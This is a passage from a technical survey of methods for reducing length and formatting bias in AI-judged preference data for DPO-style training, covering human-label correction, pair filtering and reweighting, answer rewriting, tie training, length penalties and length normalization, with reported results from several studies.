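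| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO clearly beats simple mixing in all four tests, but random flips are noise, so the first three rows measure recovery from a weakened signal more than from a bias. The fourth row is closer to the problem of a biased judge. Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the larger model on 62.4% of pairs, similar to the 60% agreement that random flipping produces. Yet the correction closed only about 60% of the gap to correct labels, compared with 77% to 92% in the other rows. Systematic errors may be harder to correct, although this is a single comparison.

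The DIPO results are less convincing. "Offline IPO" below trains on a fixed set of pairs without bias correction, while "DIPO+" gives extra weight to the human labels. In the last row, Qwen3-30B was the judge and another model, gpt-oss-20b, provided labels in place of people.

| Task | IPO, mixed labels | Offline IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79.9% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 96.4% |
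| Summaries | 66.2% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen3-30B as judge | 77.6% | 76.7% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 84.3% |

DIPO beats ordinary IPO in every test, but offline IPO often does about as well as DIPO without any correction. At the higher temperature in the last test, offline IPO reached 74.6% and DIPO only 67.8%. Xia and colleagues don't consider the two directly comparable, because only DIPO trains online. Excluding training on correct labels, DIPO+ has the highest win rate in every row. The human labels may account for most of its advantage, but the experiments don't include a policy trained on the human labels alone, which would have tested this.

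### A comparison with human labels alone

Pham and colleagues ran this comparison on images. People labeled 1,250 pairs, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labeled another 3,750. They scored two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences between images.

| Training labels | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
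| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels with the correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On the first dataset, combining corrected AI labels with a quarter of the human labels gave almost the same score as using all the human labels. On a second dataset, 25% of the human labels alone scored nearly as well as 100%, so correcting AI labels could add little.

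One result suggests caution about differences this small. Pham and colleagues repeated the test with labels from CLIP, an older image-text model that agreed with people only about half the time, so its labels contained almost no information about human preferences. For SDXL, the corrected score was 22.57, exactly the human-only result, as expected with such labels. For SD 1.5, it was 21.90, almost as high as with Qwen's labels. Something other than better labels must have produced the gain for SD 1.5, perhaps the additional images or chance.

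### How many human labels a judge can save

The correction is right on average, but it adds noise. With unlimited AI labels, the variance of a corrected rate is the variance of the difference between the human and AI labels, divided by the number of human-labeled pairs. For the 500 equally good pairs, this gives the standard error of 0.031. Using the 500 human labels alone gives 0.022. The judge makes the estimate worse because, on equally good pairs, its verdict is unrelated to which answer a person would pick.

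If each answer wins half the time across a full dataset, a human label has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between the human and judge labels has a variance equal to their rate of disagreement. The plain form of the correction therefore helps only if the judge and people agree on more than 75% of pairs. Both annotators in Xia and colleagues' DDPO tests, the random flips and Qwen3-1.7B, were well below that level. The judges in Shi and colleagues' study were just below it without reference answers and just above it with them, so an ordinary judge may be close to the point where the correction stops helping.

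A tuned version multiplies the correction by a factor λ between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge counts for less. At the best λ, the result is never noisier than human labels alone. But the developer has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, tuning therefore helps only if the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 labels and 0.04 for 500. They analyze averages but note that the argument extends to fitting a model, where each step depends on an average gradient.

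*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, even with perfect tuning, no unbiased method of combining binary human and AI labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. The next table shows this limit for balanced labels and unlimited AI labels.

| Agreement between judge and people | 1,000 human labels are worth, plain correction | 1,000 human labels are worth, best tuning |
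|---|---|---|
| 60% | 625 | 1,042 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 80% | 1,250 | 1,563 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 2,778 |

More AI labels cannot raise these figures. Pham and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With about 1,200 human labels, the corrected score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of AI-labeled pairs grew from 3,000 to 98,000. A better judge would help, but even one that agreed with humans as often as human annotators agree with each other on MT-Bench (82%) would make 1,000 human labels worth only about 1,700.

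Dorner and colleagues studied the evaluation of models rather than their training. They show that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their tests on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. The factor can be higher when judging is much easier than doing the task, and it also rises somewhat if the judge gives probabilities instead of plain verdicts.

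At 80% agreement, the variance calculation makes each human label worth 1.25. Xia and colleagues' bound for DDPO seems to make each one worth five, because the part that depends on human labels shrinks as √(ν/n), where ν is the rate of disagreement and n is the number of human labels. But the bound leaves out constant factors.

High agreement doesn't rule out a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still be off by 15 percentage points if all its errors go the same way. So a judge could pass an ordinary agreement test and still have the full 0.15 bias of the running example.

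### When people favor length too

The method corrects the judge towards human preferences, including human biases. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the estimated error is only 0.05, and the corrected loss trains towards that same 60% preference. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum still multiplies the policy's odds of the longer answer by about 58.

Dorner and colleagues make the same point about poorly instructed crowdworkers, whom they treat as another biased evaluator. A developer may get more from 500 careful expert labels than from 5,000 quick ones, especially if the experts check whether the extra text is useful.

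### Biases that nobody has named

Correcting AI labels with human labels doesn't require the developer to know what the judge's bias is, unlike order swaps, length curves and methods that fit a bias parameter without trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues consider it infeasible to list and correct every judge bias by hand. If the judge favors both length and lists more than people do, the correction acts on both, which reduces the risk of bias substitution.

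Correcting every bias at once takes more data than correcting a named one. A named length bias is one number, and every pair with answers of different lengths helps to estimate it. Without a named bias, the policy can respond to any feature that happens to match the disagreements in the human sample. Suppose 20 unrelated features each distinguish the two answers in all 500 pairs, and the judge has no bias on any of them. By chance, about one of the 20 will show an apparent error of more than 0.06. At β = 0.1, subtracting an error of that size would change the policy's odds for the feature by a factor of about 12. The policy would then learn a bias from the human sample that the judge didn't have, and the developer wouldn't know which feature to check.

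A developer can correct the known biases first, then use the human labels to correct the bias that remains. If the first step raises the judge's agreement with people from 75% to 80%, the plain correction with 1,000 human labels gives an estimate as precise as 1,250 human labels would give alone. Without the first step, the estimate would be only as precise as one from the 1,000 human labels alone.

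## Changing which answer pairs are trained on

A developer can change the answer pairs and keep the judge and the loss as they are. Which changes help depends on how a spurious feature gets from the pairs into the policy. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) summarize two routes that three of them identified in an earlier paper with Alex Semendinger.

### Two ways to learn a spurious feature

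The theory describes each answer by core features, which determine its real quality, and spurious features, which do not. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. DPO can come to rely on a spurious feature such as length in two cases:

- The average difference in length is not zero. Chosen answers are longer on average, so length by itself predicts the winner.
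- The difference in length correlates with the difference in quality. Length then picks up some of quality's predictive power, which Moya and colleagues call leakage.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help, because neither the average nor the correlation depends on the number of pairs. Making the chosen and rejected answers equally long on average removes only the bias that comes from the average.

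### Dropping pairs with a large length gap

The easiest change is to delete the pairs that differ most in length. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Olmo 3* for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their preference data came mainly from two sources. In one, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models. In the other, they automatically chose a large model's answer over a small model's. Chosen answers tended to be longer in both, because GPT-4.1 preferred longer answers and the large model wrote longer ones.

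They limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn conversation data, but not in the other data, because longer answers help with reasoning tasks. To choose the limit, they built datasets with different cutoffs, took the best-scoring model for each, and compared benchmark scores with answer length. They also read sample answers. They then trained two models with reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but gave answers they liked better.

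The filter can't distinguish a long answer that won by padding from one that won on content. Here is an invented set of eight pairs:

| Pair | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Gap | Why the chosen answer won | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 180 | +240 | It includes a necessary step | No |
| 2 | 510 | 200 | +310 | Length only | No |
| 3 | 350 | 310 | +40 | The other answer has an error | Yes |
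| 4 | 260 | 230 | +30 | Length only | Yes |
| 5 | 150 | 400 | −250 | It is correct, the other is padded and wrong | No |
| 6 | 300 | 220 | +80 | Length only | Yes |
| 7 | 600 | 250 | +350 | It answers all parts of the question | No |
| 8 | 220 | 240 | −20 | The other answer has an error | Yes |

Five of the eight pairs contain information about quality, and the other three were decided by length. Dropping every pair with a length gap above 100 tokens removes three of the first group and only one of the second. The average gap falls from about 98 tokens to 33, but the chosen answer is still the longer one in three quarters of the pairs, as before.

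Losing pair 5 is especially bad because it is the best evidence in the set that a longer answer can be worse. A one-sided filter, which drops a pair only if the *chosen* answer is more than 100 tokens longer, would keep it. The average gap would then be −24 tokens, so the data would slightly favor short answers. Some reward models have come to prefer short answers after developers curated their data.

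The length filter also removes some of the pairs whose answers differ most in quality, because weak models tend to write shorter answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that this difference in quality matters. When they first updated their judged data, they used a better judge and mostly strong models to write the answers, and the results got worse. They suspect that the two answers in each pair had become too similar in quality. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst answer fixed this.

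### Small gaps can have large effects

A small difference between paired answers can change a policy a lot if it is always in the same direction. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
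|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings beat 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings beat 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings beat 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards the three headings it was shown, whereas with DPO it learned to favour more headings and went far past anything in the data, until it made nearly every word a heading. The number of headings alone decided the label in this experiment, so ordinary data should have a weaker effect. Still, limiting the length gap between paired answers to 100 tokens does not limit how much longer the policy's answers can become. The last row is more encouraging, because the policy's number of headings hardly changed when both answers in a pair had the same number.

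### Reweighting pairs instead of dropping them

Deleting a pair sets its weight to zero. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, instead calculate a weight for each of 74,508 pairs used to train a reward model. They specify the result they want on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. In its Easy comparisons, the right answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. In its Hard comparisons, the wrong answer is. Their method has four steps:

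- Train a reward model on the original data.
- Sample many slightly altered versions of the trained network, and use them to estimate how giving each training pair more weight would change the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
- Solve for weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss.
- Train a new reward model with those weights. A negative weight, which about 5% of pairs received, means swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

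Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the Easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Some loss on the Easy comparisons is expected, since length and formatting had helped the original model there. But on harmless questions that a model should answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the longer answer was better.

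Weights based on length alone did much worse. They overcorrected, making the model more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, and they reduced accuracy more on a second benchmark. So the method uses information beyond length, although it needs a benchmark that separates style from correctness. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure their effect, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

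### Letting model size pick the winner

Olmo 3's rule of preferring the larger model's answer comes from Geng and colleagues. They started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe in which strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced the strong models and GPT-4o's scoring with two small models from the same family. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks, even though the chosen answers came from a model no stronger than the one being trained.

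This removes the judge's biases along with the judge. But the label now depends entirely on which model wrote the answer, so any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the winner. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well. Suppose the larger model's answers have some feature with probability p_c and the smaller model's with probability p_r. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, will pick the chosen answer with accuracy

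1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If the larger model uses lists in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, lists alone identify the winner 70% of the time. Checking the dataset as a whole can miss this, because the differences may cancel out if the larger model uses more lists for math but fewer for chat. The policy can still learn a separate shortcut for each kind of prompt.

Curci and colleagues compared several model pairs with a dataset that used many models and a judge:

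| Source of pairs (chosen, rejected) | Chosen answer longer | Median gap in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models with a judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |

Ettinger and colleagues used the Qwen3 pair. At about four characters per token, its median length gap is roughly 130 tokens, so a 100-token limit would remove more than half the answer pairs on prompts like these. The length bias here is much larger than in the judged data.

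Making chosen and rejected answers equal in length can still leave differences in formatting. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold type and hash marks, but not length. On math questions, it separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones well for an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias, and perfectly for another pair.

Policies trained on single-model pairs also did worse. The judged data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while single-model pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. During training, the policies learned to predict the single-model pairs' labels much more accurately than the judged labels, but without a matching improvement on benchmarks, as we would expect if they were learning to recognize the larger model's style. The evidence is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences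 and train again.

They also tried drawing answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by benchmark scores, still without a judge. This raised the average gain for three of the four policies they trained, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, but the gain remained well below that from judged data. Using more models can't remove a tendency that the stronger models share. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the winner.

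These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success. The studies used different policies, prompts and sets of benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues found that the two kinds of data improved different skills and worked best together. Combining them may also help with bias, because the judge and the size rule don't share every shortcut. However, both favor length.

### Rewriting one answer in a pair

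Instead of removing pairs, a developer can add new ones in which length no longer predicts the winner. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, make these by rewriting answers. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant:

- A content-fixed variant keeps the meaning but changes the length to match the other answer in the pair, for instance by cutting filler and repetition.
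- A length-fixed variant keeps the length but changes the content, for instance by removing details or substituting wrong information.

The content-fixed variants provide a test for length bias. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A is shortened without losing content, its first choice depended on length. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased if the preference reverses in more than half of such comparisons. By this test, 47.4% of the pairs were biased.

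For each biased pair, the method adds a comparison of B with the shortened A, labeled with B as the winner. It also adds comparisons of A with a variant that has similar length but worse content, labeled with A as the winner. The two answers in each new pair are about equally long, so the reward model has to learn to predict the label from something other than length. This produced 412,286 training examples.

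In human-labeled comparisons where people preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model agreed with them only 24.9% of the time. Training on the new pairs raised agreement to 49.3%, which removes a strong bias but is no better than guessing. On RewardBench, where guessing also gives about 50%, accuracy went from 48.6% to 50.6%, so there is little sign that the model had learned to recognize quality.

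The policy results are better. Kim and colleagues trained one policy with PPO on the original reward model and another on the corrected one. The correction raised the length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B from 19.0% to 37.2% and the raw win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. The raw win rate rose even though the answers were 45% shorter, so the gain doesn't depend on the length adjustment. The answers were also much shorter than those of the model that PPO started from, so the correction did more than stop answers from growing, and some may have become too short.

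The new pairs can introduce biases. In all 213,699 comparisons between an original answer and a version with worse content, GPT-4o-mini wrote the worse version. A reward model could rank these pairs correctly by learning to score GPT-4o-mini's wording lower. The flip test also uses a reward model to determine which answer is better at equal length, so that model's other biases can carry over into the new labels.

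### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Rewriting requires the developer to know which feature to change. *RRM* avoids this by reusing answers in the wrong place. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reason that a feature such as length or bold type looks the same whatever the prompt was, while a good answer has to fit its prompt. They therefore add answers from other, randomly chosen prompts and apply two rules:

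- If only one of the two answers was written for the prompt, it wins. This holds even if it lost its original comparison.
- If neither was written for the prompt, the result is a tie, with a target probability of one half. They call these neutral pairs.

The method combines each original pair with four off-topic answers taken from two other prompts. Pairing the two on-topic answers with these four gives eight new pairs, and pairing the four off-topic answers with each other gives six more, for a total of 14. In the first eight pairs, originally chosen and originally rejected answers appear equally often as the on-topic answer and equally often as the off-topic one. Any difference in length or format between them therefore cancels on average, including differences the developer has never noticed.

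Most of these pairs are very easy, so Liu and colleagues took a random half and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the 700,000 original pairs made 2.4 million. In the final dataset, chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones. The filter is a likely cause, since a reward model that favors longer answers will make more mistakes on pairs where the rejected answer is longer.

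They then trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on pairs labeled by different reward models. For comparison, they included ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without neutral pairs | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

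RRM has the highest win rate by both measures, with answers 29% shorter than the ordinary reward model's. The neutral pairs contribute almost nothing, so most of the benefit comes from training the reward model to reject off-topic answers, however long or well formatted. But the method also discounts real qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as clear writing. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2% overall but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

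### Training on ties

A tie between two off-topic answers contains little information about the answers a policy will write. Tie training uses two answers to the *same* prompt that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, and labels each the winner half the time. The spurious feature then has an average difference of zero and no quality difference to correlate with, so neither can teach the model to favor it.

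Let m be the implicit reward of the first answer minus that of the second. Averaging the DPO loss over the two possible winners gives

L_tie = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is smallest at m = 0, where the policy favors neither answer. In the theory's simplified policy, which weights each feature by a fixed number, the gradient with respect to the spurious weights is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

where d is the difference in spurious features. A tie has no effect on a policy that is already indifferent between the two answers. The push grows with m and levels off when m is large.

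Suppose a policy has fully learned the 65-in-100 judge's bias, so m = 0.62. The push from each tie, leaving out β and d, is ½ · tanh(0.31) = 0.15. As m shrinks, so does this push, while the biased pairs start pushing back. With K ties for every biased pair, the two balance at

σ(m) = (0.65 + 0.5K)/(1 + K)

| Ties per biased pair | m at the balance | Factor on the odds of the longer answer, at β = 0.1 |
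|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | about 490 |
| 1 | 0.30 | about 21 |
| 4 | 0.12 | about 3.3 |

Ties dilute the bias but don't completely remove it, and removing most of it can take a lot of extra training data, so it is worth choosing the ties that reduce it most. Moya and colleagues derive, to a first approximation, each tie's effect on the policy's total reliance on spurious features. This effect is the strength of the tie's push, tanh(m/2), multiplied by how much the push opposes the current bias once the policy has readjusted to the ordinary pairs. The second factor can be negative, so some ties make the bias worse.

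Calculating the second factor is expensive for a language model. Moya and colleagues therefore also propose a cheaper rule, which is to pick the ties with the largest margin, ignoring its sign. They prove that this is the best choice on average for anyone who sees only the margins, if the differences d follow a suitable normal distribution. The procedure is:

- Train a policy with DPO on the ordinary pairs.
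- Make candidate ties by changing a spurious feature of each chosen answer, for instance by removing its emojis.
- Calculate m for each candidate under the trained policy.
- Keep the ties with the largest |m| and train a new policy on the ordinary pairs plus these ties.

They tested the rule by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommends a hotel, and irrelevant details such as the building's age predict the better hotel in training. In the other, it prefers safe answers, which usually contain more emojis than unsafe ones in training. The test data reverses these correlations, so a policy that relies on them does badly. With 500 ties, choosing them by margin instead of at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% on hotels and from 59.3% to 68.4% on emojis. On hotels, 300 ties chosen by margin did better than 750 random ones. The advantage narrows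 as the number of selected ties approaches the size of the pool.

Both tasks have an edit that changes only the spurious feature, but length has no such edit, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from ordinary preference data. Choosing ties by margin could make the problem worse. If shortening an answer removes a step that the user needed, a good policy will strongly prefer the original, which gives the false tie a large margin. The rule would then select that tie, and training would make the policy indifferent to the missing step. A developer would probably need people to check the highest-ranked ties, which is much less work than checking the whole pool.

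## Length penalties and length normalization in DPO

A developer can also leave the answer pairs unchanged and modify the DPO loss. A length penalty subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias from the reward. Length normalization addresses a property of DPO itself. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), so long answers can build up larger totals than short ones. Both changes tend to shorten the policy's answers, but only the penalty addresses a bias in the labels.

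### Subtracting length from the reward

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to the objective that DPO solves. (They are not the group behind *OffsetBias*.) Their method, R-DPO, looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the price of each token. This is the original objective with r − α|y| in place of r, so it has the same kind of exact solution:

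π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−α/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

The judge's labels follow r, which still contains the judge's preference for length. Putting this r into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z(x), as before, and leaves

L_R-DPO = −E[log σ(m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))]

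where m is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The penalty now has a plus sign because the expression inside σ has to account for the label. If the chosen answer's extra length already accounts for part of its win, the policy has less left to learn from that pair.

The gradient shows this directly. The weight of each training step is now

σ(−m − α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

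In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the answers differ by 100 tokens and α is 0.0062. A pair that the longer answer won then starts with a weight of σ(−0.62) = 0.35, and a pair that the shorter answer won starts with 0.65. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 65 times in 100, the total push is 65 × 0.35 toward longer answers and 35 × 0.65 toward shorter ones. These are equal, so the policy doesn't learn to favor either length when quality is the same.

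### One price for every length gap

This value of α cancels the bias only at a gap of 100 tokens. If the judge's preference is a fixed 0.62 whatever the gap, the same α undercorrects at smaller gaps and overcorrects at larger ones. The table also includes α = 0.02, which Park and colleagues used for short summaries. Negative numbers mean a preference for the shorter answer.

| Gap in tokens | Subtracted at α = 0.0062 | Bias left | Subtracted at α = 0.02 | Bias left |
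|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.0 | −0.38 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.38 |
| 400 | 2.5 | −1.86 | 8.0 | −7.38 |

At β = 0.1, a remaining bias of −1.38 favors the shorter answer by about a million to one at the exact optimum. Training would stop far short of that, but it would push the model in the wrong direction from the first step.

Using a single α assumes that the judge's log-odds rise by the same amount with each extra token. That seems unlikely for large gaps, and the length adjustment by Dubois and colleagues uses a curve that flattens as the gap grows. The right α also depends on the dataset. The summaries averaged about 37 tokens, and at α = 0.02 a gap of 31 tokens subtracts 0.62. The same value would heavily penalize length in chat answers of several hundred tokens. The paper is also inconsistent about α for the summaries, giving values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 in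 different places.

If longer answers win because their added detail makes them better, the same α would remove that real advantage, so choosing α requires outside information about the judge's bias. A developer can also fit a bias term during training instead of setting it by hand.

### What the penalty did to trained policies

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on two human preference datasets with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the other dataset, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Although these gaps are small, ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β made them even longer.

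The penalty kept answers much closer to the length they had before preference training. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the chosen answers in the data. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, this is a fairly good result for the shorter ones.

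Park and colleagues also compared policies whose answers were about equally long. R-DPO policies with a small β had higher win rates than ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference policy. The length penalty allowed the policy to change more without making its answers longer, whereas raising β limits every kind of change.

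On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but length and KL divergence kept rising. The R-DPO policy improved steadily over two passes and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns the easy length signal first and then fails to learn subtler ones.

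Those labels came from people. In a test with AI labels, the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with model-written answers that GPT-4 ranked. The penalty had almost no effect. It reduced the average answer from 276 to 269 tokens and changed the MT-Bench score from 6.48 to 6.50.

A larger comparison showed signs of overcorrection. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained several models on UltraFeedback with α = 0.05, at which a 100-token gap counts for 5.0. For all three models that they had fine-tuned from scratch, R-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval were shorter than before preference training, and its MT-Bench scores were lower than ordinary DPO's. Qwen2-7B scored 6.16 with R-DPO, 6.73 with DPO and 6.30 before preference training. A smaller α might have avoided this. In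 reinforcement learning, Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened answers but made the policy overconfident and less accurate.

### Length and reward on the policy's own answers

Park and colleagues also measured how strongly the implicit reward correlated with length. On the training answers, the two were almost unrelated, and a strong penalty made the correlation negative. On the trained policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward, with or without the penalty. They conclude that DPO has the same weakness as a separate reward model, which can look unbiased on its training data and still favor length on new kinds of answers.

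Part of this correlation, though, arises because the implicit reward is summed over tokens. When the policy generates the answer, the expected value of log(π/π_ref) at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers have more of these terms, so their implicit rewards tend to be higher even if the policy has learned no length bias. The 30% to 46% figure is therefore an overestimate of how much of the reward is learned length bias.

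### Does DPO favor length by itself?

The same sum is the starting point for length normalization. Write ρ_t for the log-ratio of policy to reference probability at token t. An answer's implicit reward is then

β · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_|y|)

Suppose training raises every ρ_t by 0.01. The sum of ρ_t then rises by 3.0 for a chosen answer of 300 tokens and by 2.0 for a rejected answer of 200 tokens. At β = 0.1, the margin m rises by 0.1, although the policy has learned nothing about quality. If the two lengths were swapped, the margin would fall by 0.1. Training can raise nearly every token's probability by making the policy less likely to stop at each point, which makes its answers longer.

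Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter, and that the overestimated pairs then dominate training. The second claim is doubtful because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, although a longer answer does contribute more tokens to each update.

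Liu and colleagues offer a different argument, which depends on measuring how strongly the loss responds to each answer's probability rather than its log-probability. The size of the response for the chosen answer, divided by the size for the rejected answer, is π(y_l)/π(y_w). Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the loss seems to respond much more strongly to a long chosen answer than to a short rejected one. But DPO's loss is built from log-probabilities, and its responses to those are equal in size and opposite in direction, whatever the answers' lengths.

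Neither argument shows that DPO would create a length bias from unbiased labels. If long and short answers of equal quality win equally often, the uniform gain helps in half the pairs and hurts in the other half, and the exact optimum still favors neither long nor short answers. But when longer answers win more often, the sum gives the policy an easy way to fit those labels.

Lu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by splitting UltraFeedback into one subset of 27,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was always longer and another in which it was always shorter. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each. Before training, the model averaged 49.7% over five benchmarks. DPO raised the average to 51.0% with the first subset and lowered it to 40.6% with the second. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell to 6.0%. Their own method, SamPO, averaged 50.8% with the first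 subset and 49.7% with the second.

The difference is striking, but length predicts the label perfectly in both subsets, so a policy that learned to write very short answers from the second subset would be fitting its labels correctly. The experiment shows that SamPO weakens DPO's response to a length signal, wherever the signal comes from. A test on pairs in which long and short answers won equally often would have been better evidence of a fault in the loss.

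### Averaging, sampling and discounting tokens

Length-normalized DPO replaces each sum with an average. Its margin is

(β/|y_w|) · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − (β/|y_l|) · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))

A uniform gain of 0.01 per token now adds the same amount to both answers, so it cancels. But the β log Z(x) terms are now divided by two different lengths and no longer cancel, so minimizing the loss no longer exactly solves the KL-penalized objective.

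The values of β in this loss and in DPO aren't comparable either, because this loss divides β by the answer's length. Developers commonly use β = 5 with this loss and 0.1 with DPO. For an answer of 250 tokens, β/|y| is 0.02, so a given change in the answer's log-probability moves the margin a fifth as much as it would in DPO.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also average over tokens but drop the reference policy. Their margin is

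(β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ

The target margin γ is the amount by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one, usually between 0.5 and 1.5. Length normalization is much more important without a reference policy. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a 300-token answer totals −300 and a 200-token answer totals −200, so a loss computed on these sums would start with the short answer ahead by 100. To make a long chosen answer win, training would have to raise the probability of long text in general. DPO removes this gap by subtracting the reference policy's totals, which are almost the same as the model's at the start of training.

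The results fit this explanation. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPO, the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the policy produced long, repetitive text. They also measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability, which was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Yet DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, so this correlation is a poor predictor of how long a policy's answers will be.

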